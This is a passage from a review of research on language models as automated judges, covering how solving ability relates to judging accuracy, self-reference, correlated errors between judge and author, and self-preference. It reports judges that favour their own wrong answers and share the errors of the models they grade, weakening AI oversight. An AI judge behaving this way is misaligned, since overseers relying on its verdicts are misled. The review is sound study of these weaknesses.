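Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, began with 37 general-purpose models and asked them to judge the safety and quality of outputs. Models with at least 32 billion parameters generally did best, but Qwen2.5 14B also judged well, and Gemini 1.5 Flash beat the more expensive Gemini 1.5 Pro. Five models trained specifically as judges or safety filters did worse on average than the general-purpose Qwen2.5 7B, though some tasks were outside the safety filters'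 intended use.

The study is less useful for our question than we might expect from one with 37 models. Biskupski and Kleber did not measure how well the models solve tasks, so the results relate judging only to model size. One person labelled all 534 items. Only 12 models reached the full test, and some dropped out for reasons other than poor judgment, such as unreliable formatting, slow responses, or content filters that blocked the material.

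Other exceptions are too small to mean much. *Judge's Verdict* tested 54 judges and found that Llama 3 70B had the highest correlation with human grades, at 0.880. The much newer GPT-4.5 reached 0.874, and 36 of the 54 judges reached at least 0.80. Most models were good enough at this task that we can learn little from their exact order.

A single judging score can also hide large differences between subjects. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, reports that Qwen2.5 7B judged maths with 95.9% accuracy but general reasoning with only 58.7%. Formatting errors do not explain such gaps, since the top judges followed the required format more than 99.8% of the time. The researchers suspect that the Qwen2.5 models were trained on a lot of maths. This would fit the idea that the better a model is at a subject, the better it judges answers in that subject, though the researchers did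 not control for other differences between the models.

How well a model judges also depends on the kind of error. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) compared seven judges on answers with different kinds of flaws. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest model in general, was the worst at noticing that an answer had left something out, while GPT-4o-mini, the weakest, tied for first. This pattern appeared in both sets of flawed answers, each written by a different model. In the second set, the rank correlation between general judging and spotting omissions was −0.27 across the seven judges. With so few judges, and scores within ten points of each other, this is too weak to show that better judges are worse at spotting omissions. The results do suggest that a good overall judge can be relatively weak at catching a particular kind of error.

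### General ability, small samples and wide ranges

General ability alone could produce correlations as high as these. If general ability correlates at 0.89 with both solving and judging, and nothing else connects the two, then solving and judging will correlate at 0.89 × 0.89, or about 0.79, almost exactly the correlation Chen and colleagues found on MATH500.

A developer who wants to train a better judge needs to know whether solving and judging are also directly linked, because teaching a model to solve more maths problems would improve its judging only if they are.

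Most of these studies also tested few models. With 11 models, a correlation of 0.795 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.37 to 0.94, and the interval for the MMLU correlation of 0.708 extends down to 0.19. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the usual formula treats the models as independent. Chen and colleagues' 11 judges came from three families, and models in the same family share much of their training.

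The range of models also affects the correlation. If the relationship between solving and judging is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, narrowing the range changes the correlation from r to:

r′ = r · u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here u is the spread of solving scores in the narrower group divided by the spread in the full group. If r is 0.9 in the full group and u is one third, the correlation in the narrower group falls to about 0.57, even though the underlying relationship is the same.

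The scores that Liu and colleagues report for 23 models, from Gemma 2 2B to Gemini 2.0 Flash, show the same effect. Across all 23, the Spearman correlation between writing performance on Arena-Hard and judging performance on AlignEval is about 0.89, with GPT-4o as the standard for both. Among the ten best writers, it is only about 0.46. The second figure is imprecise because it rests on ten models, but it is more relevant to most developers, since few would consider using Gemma 2 2B as a judge.

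*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) found a similar pattern in decision models, which answer set questions such as "which response is better?" with probabilities rather than text. Across 12 models, scores on a general leaderboard correlated with judging accuracy at 0.96, or 0.89 without the Kev family. On another leaderboard, which covered nine of the models, removing Kev lowered the correlation from 0.95 to 0.78. The one Kev model in the main comparison was the weakest judge, so removing it narrows the range of judging accuracy. However, the leaderboard entries for Kev were for later versions than the ones Subramanian tested.

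This is better evidence than most that general ability predicts judging ability, because neither leaderboard contains judging tasks and the judges did not evaluate their own answers. But decision models don't write answers, so it provides little evidence about generation ability. It shows that models that are good at answering set questions are also good at answering the specific question of which response is better.

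### Isolating one ability

To test whether a particular ability matters, researchers have to compare models that differ in that ability but are otherwise alike. One way is a regression with several predictors, which estimates how judging performance changes with one ability while the others stay fixed. Son, Ko and colleagues (2024) did a simple version of this in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*. Their benchmark, KUDGE, has judges evaluate responses to Korean questions, many of them about Korean culture, and compares their judgments with human ratings.

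Son and colleagues tested whether a good judge of Korean text needs to be good at Korean. They used two scores to predict how well models judge Korean text: a combined score from several Korean benchmarks, and a score on RewardBench, which tests judging in English. After they removed the part of each score that model size could explain, the RewardBench score had a significant effect on judging, but the Korean score did not.

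This suggests that judging skill carries over from one language to another, and that being good at Korean adds little. It also shows that size alone does not account for differences between judges. But size is an imperfect measure of general ability, since newer models often beat older ones of the same size. A model trained well for its size would tend to do well on both RewardBench and KUDGE, so the regression can't separate a specific judging skill from good training in general.

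The regressions also appear to have included only about eight to twelve of the 20 models for which KUDGE has results, judging by the reported fit statistics. With so few models, neither regression as a whole would be statistically significant, so the failure to find an effect of Korean ability is weak evidence that there is none.

Sample size is a serious obstacle for any study of this kind. If solving ability correlates at 0.9 with general ability, the estimated effect of solving has about 5.3 times the variance it would have if the two were uncorrelated (1 / (1 − 0.9²)), so a study would need about five times as many models to reach the same precision. None of the comparisons above includes solving, knowledge, instruction-following and calibration in one regression, and with 10 to 20 models the results would be too imprecise to be useful.

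Another approach is to match models on general ability and see whether they still differ as judges. Two models tested in KUDGE, Qwen1.5 72B and Mixtral 8x22B, are roughly matched, with similar scores on a Korean knowledge test (51 and 48) and on RewardBench (77 and 80). Yet they average 46 and 67 on KUDGE. Most of the gap comes from grading single responses on a scale from 1 to 5, where Qwen's accuracy was 15%, about half of what random guessing would achieve. When the two models chose the better of two responses, they scored 76% and 85%. Qwen's grading score is so far below chance that it suggests Qwen used the scale differently from the human raters. The two models therefore probably differ much less in their ability to tell good responses from bad than their averages suggest.

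If solving skill contributes directly to judging, a model that is unusually good at solving problems in one subject should also be unusually good at judging answers in that subject. General ability cannot produce this pattern, because it raises a model's scores in every subject. Tan and colleagues' results for four models and four subjects allow a rough test. After subtracting each model's average and each subject's average, the correlation between the remaining solving and judging scores is about −0.03. For instance, Llama 3.1 405B solved the most reasoning problems of the four models, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much better at judging answers to them.

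This gives some reason to doubt that the strong overall correlation on JudgeBench comes from solving the particular problems, but the evidence is not strong. Some subjects have only about 50 questions, so chance alone moves their scores by around seven points. The same test with 20 models and several hundred questions per subject would be much more convincing and would need no new methods.

The cleanest comparison changes one thing about a single model. Subramanian did this with Qwen3.5 4B, a small model that can give a verdict immediately or write out its reasoning first. Its accuracy on JudgeBench was 65.6% without reasoning and 84.0% with it. Size, knowledge and training were the same in both cases, so they cannot explain the difference. The two figures are not perfectly comparable, because Subramanian averaged the first over both orders of the responses and ran the second in only one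 order. But that is probably not enough to explain a gap of 18 points, which is about as large as the gap between the best and worst of the 14 decision models in the same study.

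## Comparisons question by question: does a model judge best what it can answer?

Better solvers are usually better judges, but this does not tell us whether a given model judges best on the questions it can answer. Suppose one model solves 50% of questions and judges 60% of answers correctly, while another solves 90% and judges 85% correctly, and each judges equally well whether or not it solved the question. If other models fell close to the line through these two, the correlation between solving and judging accuracy across models would be near 1, even though the two are unrelated within each model. In this example, solving accuracy helps in choosing a judge, but knowing which questions the judge can answer does not help in deciding which of its verdicts to trust.

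### Eleven judges on 21 tasks

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied both relationships in *Do Before You Judge*. They tested 11 judges from the Llama, Mistral, Gemini and Gemma families on 21 tasks: 14 subjects from MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU; three sets of school-level maths problems, including GSM8K; and four sets of chatbot comparisons. Each task had 100 questions. Three mostly weaker models (Ministral 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B) wrote the answers, so each judge gave 300 verdicts per task. Each judge also answered every question itself in a separate prompt.

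Across models, better solvers again tended to be better judges. Each judge also had a much higher F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate) on the questions it had solved. On MMLU Pro, Llama 3.1 405B scored 89% on questions it had solved and 33% on those it had missed.

Much of that difference could arise even if being able to answer a question didn't help a model judge answers to it. Other models tend to miss the same questions as the judge, and F1 falls when fewer answers are correct. A judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones has an F1 of 90% when 80% of the answers are correct, but 51% when 20% are.

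Lin and colleagues therefore calculated a partial correlation, which holds the correctness of the answer fixed:

r(G,J|A) = [r(G,J) − r(G,A) · r(J,A)] / √[(1 − r(G,A)²)(1 − r(J,A)²)]

For each verdict, G is 1 if the judge solved the question itself, J is 1 if its verdict was right, and A is 1 if the answer it judged was correct. Each r on the right-hand side is an ordinary Pearson correlation. Suppose that, for the same judge, half the answers are correct and G and A correlate at 0.4. Even if solving a question has no effect on the judge's verdicts, G and J will correlate at about 0.14, because the judge does better on correct answers and those come mostly from questions it can solve. The partial correlation, which controls for A, is zero in this case.

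For their main results, they reported this figure for each judge on GSM8K, MMLU Pro and the writing questions of MT-Bench. Of the 33 values, 25 were below 0.3 and the other eight were between 0.3 and 0.5. They conclude that a model's ability to judge is largely independent of its ability to answer.

The correctness of the answer mattered more. On all three datasets, every judge called more answers correct than were correct. The excess was 1 to 7 percentage points on GSM8K, 11 to 22 on MMLU Pro and 23 to 36 on MT-Bench writing. This leniency can make a judge look more skilled than it is. On MMLU Pro questions that the judge had missed but the other model had solved, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite did better than the stronger Gemini 2.0 Flash. Every answer in that group is correct, so the more lenient judge scores higher.

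### How weak the link is

"Largely independent" is too strong a description of these numbers. All 33 values are positive, and the highest possible correlation between two yes-or-no variables depends on how common each "yes" is. Consider a judge that solves 60% of questions and gives the right verdict on 85% of answers. Even if all its wrong verdicts were on questions it had failed to solve, the correlation between solving and judging would be only 0.51. The absence of values above 0.5 is therefore weak evidence of independence.

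A correlation that sounds weak can also matter in practice. If we ignore the adjustment for the answer's correctness, a correlation of 0.25 for this judge would mean that its verdicts are right about 92% of the time on questions it can solve and 74% of the time on the rest. Its error rate would be more than three times as high on the questions it cannot solve.

Some of the 33 values also rest on very few cases. The stronger judges solve nearly all of GSM8K, and a judge that solves 97 of the 100 problems gives only nine verdicts on problems it missed. F1 on the missed problems ranged from 0% for Llama 3.1 405B to 91% for Mistral Large 2, a spread that is probably mostly noise. Lin and colleagues excluded GSM8K from one of their breakdowns for this reason, but it still supplies a third of the 33 values. Mistral Medium 3 solved every problem in another maths set, so its correlation there is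 undefined, but they list it as zero.

The MT-Bench values have a different problem, which is that both tasks were forms of judging. The questions have no correct answer, so "answering" meant choosing the better of two chatbot responses, and "judging" meant deciding whether another model had chosen well. MMLU Pro is therefore the best evidence, with 4,200 verdicts per judge. Its partial correlations range from 0.13 to 0.29 and average 0.23.

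Question difficulty probably pushes these figures up. A hard question is harder both to solve and to judge, and whether one other model got it right measures its difficulty only roughly. The cleanest way to remove the effect of difficulty is to compare right and wrong answers to the same question. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, with Claude Sonnet as the judge. They measured how often it scored a correct answer higher than a wrong one, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 50%. On factual questions, the figure was 86% when the two answers could come from different questions and 74% when they came from the same one. A judge that based its scores only on how easy each question looked could beat 50% on the first measure but not on the second.

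They take nearly the opposite view to Lin and colleagues. They model a judge without a reference answer as a hidden solver that works out its own answer and compares it with what it is judging, much like the baseline in the theory section, and they treat the result as a ceiling on the judge's score. Sonnet solved 27% of the research-level maths questions, which had five options, so its ceiling as a judge was 54%, and it scored 49%. It solved 57% of the factual questions, for a ceiling of 78%, and scored 74%. Claude Haiku also stayed below its ceiling on the factual questions.

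On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Haiku scored 79%, above its ceiling of 69%. There was only one answer per question, so question difficulty may have inflated the score. Seeing a candidate answer may also have helped Haiku solve the question. Three comparisons below the ceiling are not much support for the model behind the ceiling, but they fit the idea that a judge needs some ability to solve a type of question before its verdicts are useful. This could be true even if answering a particular question correctly is only weakly linked to judging it correctly.

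### Showing the judge its own answer

As a remedy, Lin and colleagues give the judge its own earlier answer, labeled as the reference answer, a method they call self-reference. It raised the partial correlations by about 0.35 on average, and 22 of the 33 were then above 0.5. They argue that developers who use this method can choose judges by how well the models answer questions.

The method itself partly links the two skills. For example, the judge in the theory section only checks whether answers match its own. With a solving rate of 60% and a 10% chance of repeating a wrong answer, its partial correlation would be about 0.84 when it grades a model with 70% accuracy. A higher correlation therefore does not necessarily mean a better judge, because it can also result from worse grading on the questions the judge missed.

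Self-reference raised judges' scores for spotting the wrong answer from 0.46–0.75 to 0.78–0.97 on MMLU Pro questions that they had solved and the other model had not. (The paper calls these F1 scores, but by its definition F1 would be zero whenever no answer in the group is correct, so these must be another variant.) On questions the judges had missed, self-reference made them judge worse, because they rejected correct answers that differed from their own. Overall, it helped on MMLU Pro only for judges that could solve more than about half the questions.

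Using the judge's own answers as a reference can also distort comparisons between models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own, and understated the accuracy of stronger models. Some judges were especially generous to models from the same provider. Grading against the judge's own answers would probably introduce the same errors, so it suits filtering a weaker model's answers better than ranking models near the judge's level.

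The improvement on solved questions still suggests that judges sometimes failed to solve the question first, as Lin and colleagues' standard prompt told them to, or reached different answers when they did. Otherwise, showing them their earlier answers would have changed little. *S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that models choosing the better of two responses chose wrongly on 14.9% to 35.2% of the problems they could solve. It attributes these errors to models solving problems less well while judging. This could explain Lin and colleagues' result, since a model that reaches the right answer alone may fail to reach it when shown two other solutions.

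### One model in both roles

Research on whether models can evaluate what they produce predates these studies. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposes that models learn to produce expert-looking output without the understanding a person would need to produce it. It compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets, both at writing a response and at picking the correct one from several candidates. On 10 of the 13, at least one model was better than people at writing a response but worse at picking the correct one.

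This finding compares models with people, so it does not show that models are worse at picking than at writing. Those two scores are hard to compare because the difficulty of picking depends on the wrong candidates. On one set of news summaries, GPT-4 picked correctly every time when the wrong candidates were off topic, but 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong.

The researchers also had the models answer questions about text the models had just written. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spent years sketching designs for a house, then said that the friends had sketched only one design. The researchers assumed, but did not test, that people would answer such questions about their own writing almost perfectly.

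Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation*, brought the question to judging. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2, an early Google model, answered 905 trivia questions and judged other models' answers to them. GPT-4 answered 88% correctly and judged 80% correctly on average. GPT-3.5 also judged less accurately than it answered (62% against 79%), but PaLM-2 did the reverse (70% against 66%). Their counts also allow a comparison between questions that each judge had solved and questions it had missed:

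| Judge | Correct answers accepted, question solved | Correct answers accepted, question missed | Wrong answers rejected, question solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 86% | 73% | 32% |
| GPT-4 | 79% | 78% | 80% |
| PaLM-2 | 91% | 89% | 16% |

GPT-4 and PaLM-2 accepted correct answers almost as often on questions they had got wrong as on those they had got right. A judge that only compared answers with its own could not do this. Oh and colleagues call such verdicts unfaithful because they don't follow from the model's apparent knowledge. A more charitable explanation is that the models recognised correct answers they could not recall.

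Leniency is the better explanation for PaLM-2, since it accepted 84% of wrong answers even to questions it had solved. Recognition is more plausible for GPT-4, which rejected most wrong answers to questions it had solved. But the published counts don't include how many wrong answers GPT-4 rejected on questions it had missed, and without that figure we can't distinguish recognition from leniency. GPT-4's middle figure is also based on only 45 answers.

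The link between judging and answering may also differ from model to model. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) tested 14 models on judging and producing appropriate language. In one task, the model either judged whether a conclusion followed from some statements or filled in a missing word to make it follow. GPT-4o filled in the word correctly on 92% of the items it had judged correctly and 14% of those it had misjudged. For Mistral 7B, the pattern was reversed, at 24% and 79%.

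Understanding an item is unlikely to make Mistral worse at completing it. Unlike Lin and colleagues, Sieker and Zarrieß did not hold the correctness of the judged statement fixed, so a habit of answering "true" or "false" could produce gaps in either direction. Formatting also affected the results. Only 5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdicts on this task were readable, which lowered its judging accuracy to 5%.

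### Consistency between answers and verdicts

Another approach measures only whether a model's verdicts agree with its own answers, regardless of whether they are correct. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, give the example of ChatGPT, which in September 2023 answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8 but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15.

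A model that always approved its own answers would look perfectly consistent, so the study ruled this out in two ways. For some tasks, the model wrote both a correct and an incorrect answer and later had to identify which was which. For others, it chose between its own answer and an alternative, shown in random order. Guessing therefore gives 50% consistency. GPT-4 averaged 76%, with 95% on factual questions but only 62% on a puzzle that required changing one number in an equation to reach a target.

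A model can judge well and still be counted as inconsistent. If it tries to write a funnier sentence and fails, a good judge should prefer the original, but the measure counts that verdict as inconsistent. Even so, agreement between a model's answers and its verdicts is some evidence that they are correct. Li and colleagues trained Alpaca 30B, an older open model, only on examples where its answers and verdicts agreed. Its consistency rose from 60% to more than 90%, and both its answers and its verdicts became more accurate, although the researchers had not used labels showing which were correct.

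A model can be consistent and still be wrong. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) measured whether 10 leading models applied 491 concepts the same way when writing and when evaluating their own writing. In a clinical test, the more consistent models were more prone to physician-confirmed mistakes. Ten models are too few to establish a general trade-off between consistency and accuracy, but the result is a reason to avoid choosing a judge for its consistency.

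### Judging an answer with the source in view

In most of these studies, a model might fail as a judge because it lacks a fact. Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?*, removed this possibility by giving two models a passage containing the information they needed. Each model answered a question about the passage and then judged its own answer with the passage still available. On three of four benchmarks, the models answered more accurately than they judged. The exception was MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts.

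If both scores are plain accuracies, the models judged worse than it sounds, because on three benchmarks they would have been more accurate if they had approved all their own answers. However, approving every answer is hard to beat when most answers are right, and MuSiQue may be the exception because the models got more of its questions wrong.

Bandyopadhyay also looked at attention, which determines how much a model draws on each earlier part of the text as it processes the next. While judging, the models gave the passage only a third to a fifth of the attention they gave it while answering, and they gave very little to the answer they were judging. This suggests that they often reached a verdict without checking the answer against the passage, which would explain how a model can misjudge an answer it could find in the text.

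Attention is imperfect evidence of what a model uses, because information from the passage can reach the verdict indirectly, through the words in between. Changing the passage or the answer and seeing whether the verdict changes would test the explanation more directly. Bandyopadhyay instead trained the models further on each task, to check whether the gap came from too little training. Training on answering made them approve too many answers, and training on judging made their answers worse.

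## Experiments that vary the problem, the answer's author and the judge

Whether a judge reaches the right verdict depends on the judge, the problem and the answer's author. Question-by-question comparisons can't fully separate these influences. Researchers can separate them better by having many models answer the same problems and judge one another's answers.

### Harder problems

Zhou and colleagues varied the problem, the answer's author and the judge, using GPT-4o and 14 open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. They took 2,347 maths problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 verbal reasoning problems from 12 benchmarks. Each model answered every problem 64 times, and the share of correct answers across all the models measured the problem's difficulty. Each model then judged eight answers per problem from every model, half of them correct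 where possible. The judges had no reference answer and explained their reasoning before each verdict.

As problems got harder, judges accepted a smaller share of correct answers in every subject and model family. The share of wrong answers they rejected showed no consistent trend. The solve-and-compare judge in the theory section would behave similarly. If 10% of its wrong solutions repeated the author's mistake, a fall in its solving rate from 90% to 30% would also lower its true positive rate from 90% to 30%, but its true negative rate only from 99% to 93%.

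To test whether judges work like this, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini read GPT-4o's explanations. In 39.1% of GPT-4o's wrongful rejections on hard problems, its own solution contained a mistake. The share was lower on easier problems.

About 60% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems therefore had no detected solving mistake, and some of these rejections may have been justified. Zhou and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its final result was right, whatever the reasoning, but they prompted judges to look for mistakes. A judge that rejected a lucky guess backed by bad reasoning would be marked wrong. Lucky guesses probably make up a larger share of correct answers when multiple-choice problems are hard, which could also explain part of the fall in the true positive rate.

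Better evidence comes from the hard verbal reasoning problems, where judges scored below 50% balanced accuracy, worse than guessing. Many of these problems have only three or four options. A judge that always solved a three-option problem incorrectly, then compared its answer with the one it was judging, would reject every correct answer and accept a wrong answer about half the time, because there are only two wrong options. Its balanced accuracy would be 25%. The same judge would score 44% with ten options, as in the knowledge questions, and close to 50% with open-ended maths answers. Judges fell below chance only on the verbal reasoning problems, as this account predicts.

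### Stronger authors

Judges missed more errors when a stronger model had written the answers. To compare the answering models on the same problems, Zhou and colleagues used only those that every model had got wrong at least once. As a judge, Qwen2.5 72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers from Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those from Qwen3 32B. Judges accepted most correct answers, and the strength of the model that wrote them made much less difference.

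Part of the difference in this example could come from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 having the same developer. But the pattern held for nearly all the judges, so that can't be the main reason. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, had already found something similar with Llama 2 and Qwen2 models. For a given judge, filtering out the answers it scored poorly helped less as the model that wrote the answers got larger.

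Zhou and colleagues attribute the pattern to the kinds of mistakes that models make. They had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic mathematical errors and missing final answers. These errors were less common in stronger models' wrong answers. A judge can catch a contradiction without solving the problem, but if a strong model overlooks one case and reasons consistently from there, the judge has to notice the missing case.

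Errors in the answer key could also contribute. If the key is wrong, a strong author's correct answer counts as a mistake, and a judge that accepts it seems to have missed an error. A weak author is more likely to be truly wrong on the same problem. Faulty keys are unlikely to explain a fall from 68% to 17%, but they could matter more for today's best models, because many of their apparent errors on older benchmarks may be due to faulty labels.

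Because weaker models' errors are easier to catch, a good judge can narrow a weak author's gap with a stronger one. On 181 fairly easy maths problems, Gemma 2 27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than Gemma 2 9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the difference was 2.5 points. This reduction was unusually large; across all the problems in a subject, filtering typically closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger author.

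### When a better solver makes a better judge

Better solvers were better judges overall, but Zhou and colleagues found that the benefit depended on the problems' difficulty. On medium-difficulty problems, where 40% to 50% of answers were correct, judges' balanced accuracy rose steadily with their solving ability (correlations above 0.9).

On hard maths problems, judging improved with solving ability at first and then levelled off. In one group of these problems, Qwen3 32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5 72B about 40%, yet both judged answers with a balanced accuracy of about 70%. On hard verbal problems, solving ability was almost unrelated to judging ability.

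The pattern reversed on the easiest problems. Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 32B both solved nearly all of the easiest maths problems, but their balanced accuracy as judges differed by about ten points. When every judge solves close to 100% of the problems, the small differences in their solving scores are of little use for predicting how well they judge. Zhou and colleagues suggest that skill at spotting subtle errors matters more here. If so, a solving benchmark would be a poor way to choose between strong judges of easy work.

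These results also suggest when a small judge is good enough. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5 7B as a filter for maths answers. The two raised accuracy by similar amounts on the hardest and easiest problems, and when a strong model had written the answers. In those cases neither raised it by more than about ten points, so the small judge was a good substitute mainly where neither judge helped much.

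Like the other judges, two Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering accepted more correct answers on easier problems and missed more of the strong authors' errors. Unlike the other judges, they also rejected more wrong answers as problems got easier. All the models in the study are now well behind the best, so the difficulty at which being a better solver stops making a model a better judge has probably moved. A problem that was hard for these models may be easy or only moderately hard for a current one.

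### Checking oneself, relatives and other families

Lu and colleagues tested whether it matters how closely the judge is related to the answer's author. They used 37 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and nine benchmarks covering puzzles, maths, science and general knowledge. Their main comparison covered 21 post-trained models, which had been trained further after first learning to predict text. Each model judged its own answers, those of other models in its family and those of models in other families.

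Better solvers were more accurate judges in all three settings. The verifier gain from their filtering was largest when they checked other families' answers and smallest when they checked their own, where they gained no more than weaker solvers did. They were more likely than weaker solvers to accept wrong answers from themselves and from other models in their family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

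When a strong model checks its own answers, it is checking a strong author, while the other families include many weak ones. That alone can produce a large difference in gain, since a strong author leaves fewer errors to filter out. Zhou and colleagues also found that strong authors' errors are harder to catch, which could explain why strong models accept more wrong answers when they check themselves. The results therefore don't establish that strong models are blind to their own errors. To isolate the effect of kinship, we would need to compare each model's judgments of its own answers with its judgments of answers by an equally strong author from another family.

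Lu and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They measured how similar 12 models' solutions were by converting them into vectors, using a program that gives similar texts similar vectors, and comparing the vectors for each pair of models. Judges accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the author's. Among pairs from different families, the gain also fell as similarity rose. This supports their advice to choose a judge whose reasoning differs from the author's. However, strong models may write solutions that resemble one another's, so similarity could partly reflect the author's strength.

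Some of the "different families" were also related. Lu and colleagues treated DeepSeek as a separate family, but the DeepSeek models they tested were Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Counting such pairs as unrelated probably understates the advantage of a judge from an unrelated family.

The same study compared Qwen models before and after post-training. Post-training raised solving accuracy by 8.2% on average for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. It reduced the gain from self-checking but increased the gain from checking other families' answers. The second result is easier to interpret because the models that wrote the answers stayed largely the same and only the judge changed. It suggests that post-training made these models better judges as well as better solvers, although it can't show which part of the training was responsible.

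### Does self-checking improve with scale?

Song and colleagues seem to have found the opposite about self-checking, since the benefit they measured grew with the model's training compute. They had each model write 128 answers per problem and score them, then measured how much accuracy rose after filtering out low-scoring answers. They call this improvement the generation-verification gap, but it is closer to verifier gain than to a difference between judging and solving scores.

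The measure that grew steadily was a relative one, which divides the improvement by the room left for improvement:

relative gap = (accuracy after filtering − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

They calculated this for each problem and then averaged. To see how it differs from the absolute gap, suppose that filtering raises one model's accuracy on a problem from 40% to 52% and another's from 90% to 93%. The first model gains 12 points, which is 20% of the possible improvement, while the second gains 3 points, which is 30%. Song and colleagues found no similar growth in the absolute gap, and Lu and colleagues measured only absolute gains, so the two studies conflict less than they appear to.

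They also tested different kinds of models. Song and colleagues mainly used base models (models without post-training) from 2024 or earlier. Lu and colleagues found that self-checking still helped the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models somewhat, but barely helped Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models. They suggest that the newer models already check their work while solving, so a separate check adds little. To test this, they searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait". These appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

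This explanation is plausible, and it would also explain why strong models accept so many of their own wrong answers. If a model has already corrected the errors it can recognise, only the errors it can't recognise remain. But the keyword count shows only that newer models use the language of checking, not that checking fixes their mistakes. A better test would prevent the newer models from checking while they solve, then see whether a separate check helps again.

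Both studies found that self-checking helps little with factual recall. Song and colleagues gave Qwen2 models 3,610 trivia questions. The largest answered 41% correctly, but filtering changed accuracy by less than one percentage point at every model size. The models were judging their own wrong answers, which are presumably the ones they find most plausible, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that recognising a fact is easier than recalling it.

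A weak judge can also fail on tasks that are easy to check in theory. On four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the accuracy of Qwen2 72B from about 9% to 26%, but it didn't help the smaller Qwen2 models. Looking for repeated digits is simple, but the judge still has to do it reliably. In Lu and colleagues' study, Sudoku, logic puzzles and maths produced larger gains than questions about science or general knowledge.

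### Shared errors

A judge can make the same mistakes as the author even when the two models come from different families. Suppose a judge solves 60% of the questions and accepts only answers that match its own. Two authors are also 60% accurate, but when both the judge and the author are wrong, the judge's answer matches the first author's 10% of the time and the second author's 50% of the time. If the judge and each author succeed and fail independently, the judge accepts 37.6% of the first author's answers and 44% of the second's. The second author seems better only because its errors overlap more with the judge's. This overlap depends on both models, so testing the judge alone can't measure it.

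*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure of overlap called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). It uses the same formula as Cohen's kappa but defines observed and expected agreement differently.

Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option, given the probabilities they assign to each. Expected agreement is how often they would agree if they kept their accuracy but made errors independently, spread evenly over the wrong options. For two models with 60% accuracy on ten-option questions, expected agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 / 9, or about 38%. If they agree on 60% of the questions, CAPA is about 0.36.

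CAPA adjusts for accuracy because two accurate models will often agree even if their errors are unrelated. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, whereas a measure based only on whether each model was right would count them as agreement.

Goel and colleagues then had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models to MMLU-Pro questions, without a reference answer. They measured accuracy and the overlap between judges' and models' errors separately, by giving the models the same questions in multiple-choice form. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled its own, and the correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5 72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

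Much of the 0.84 correlation comes from the accuracy of the models that wrote the answers, since more accurate models deserve higher scores and also tend to resemble capable judges more. After controlling for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. They were generally lower for the larger judges but still statistically significant.

The control for accuracy is imperfect. A model may do better on free-text questions than its multiple-choice score suggests, and its measured similarity to the judge could partly reflect this extra ability. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that establishing cause would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, which is hard. Still, a judge that relies partly on its own solutions should show this kind of bias.

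It may also be getting harder to find a judge with different weaknesses from the model it judges. Goel and colleagues compared the errors of 130 open models and found more overlap among the more capable ones. They compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, so the trend does not simply come from companies releasing several versions of the same model. A judge from another company may therefore still tend to make the same errors as the model it judges. A developer can measure the overlap by giving both models a sample of questions with known answers.

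### Self-preference

The judge and author are most alike when they are the same model. A judge may favour its own answers because it is biased or because they are better. Chen and colleagues, whose 11 judges compared their own answers with other models', separate these cases by using pairs in which only one answer is correct. Self-preference is legitimate if the judge's own answer is correct and harmful if the other answer is.

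Strong models scored very well on one measure and very badly on another. When Qwen2.5 72B's answer to a MATH500 problem was wrong and the alternative was correct, it chose its own answer 86% of the time. Yet it was right in about 97% of all the cases where it preferred its own answer, because a strong solver's answer is rarely the wrong one. The 97% mostly reflects how well the model solves problems, so the 86% is better evidence of how it judges.

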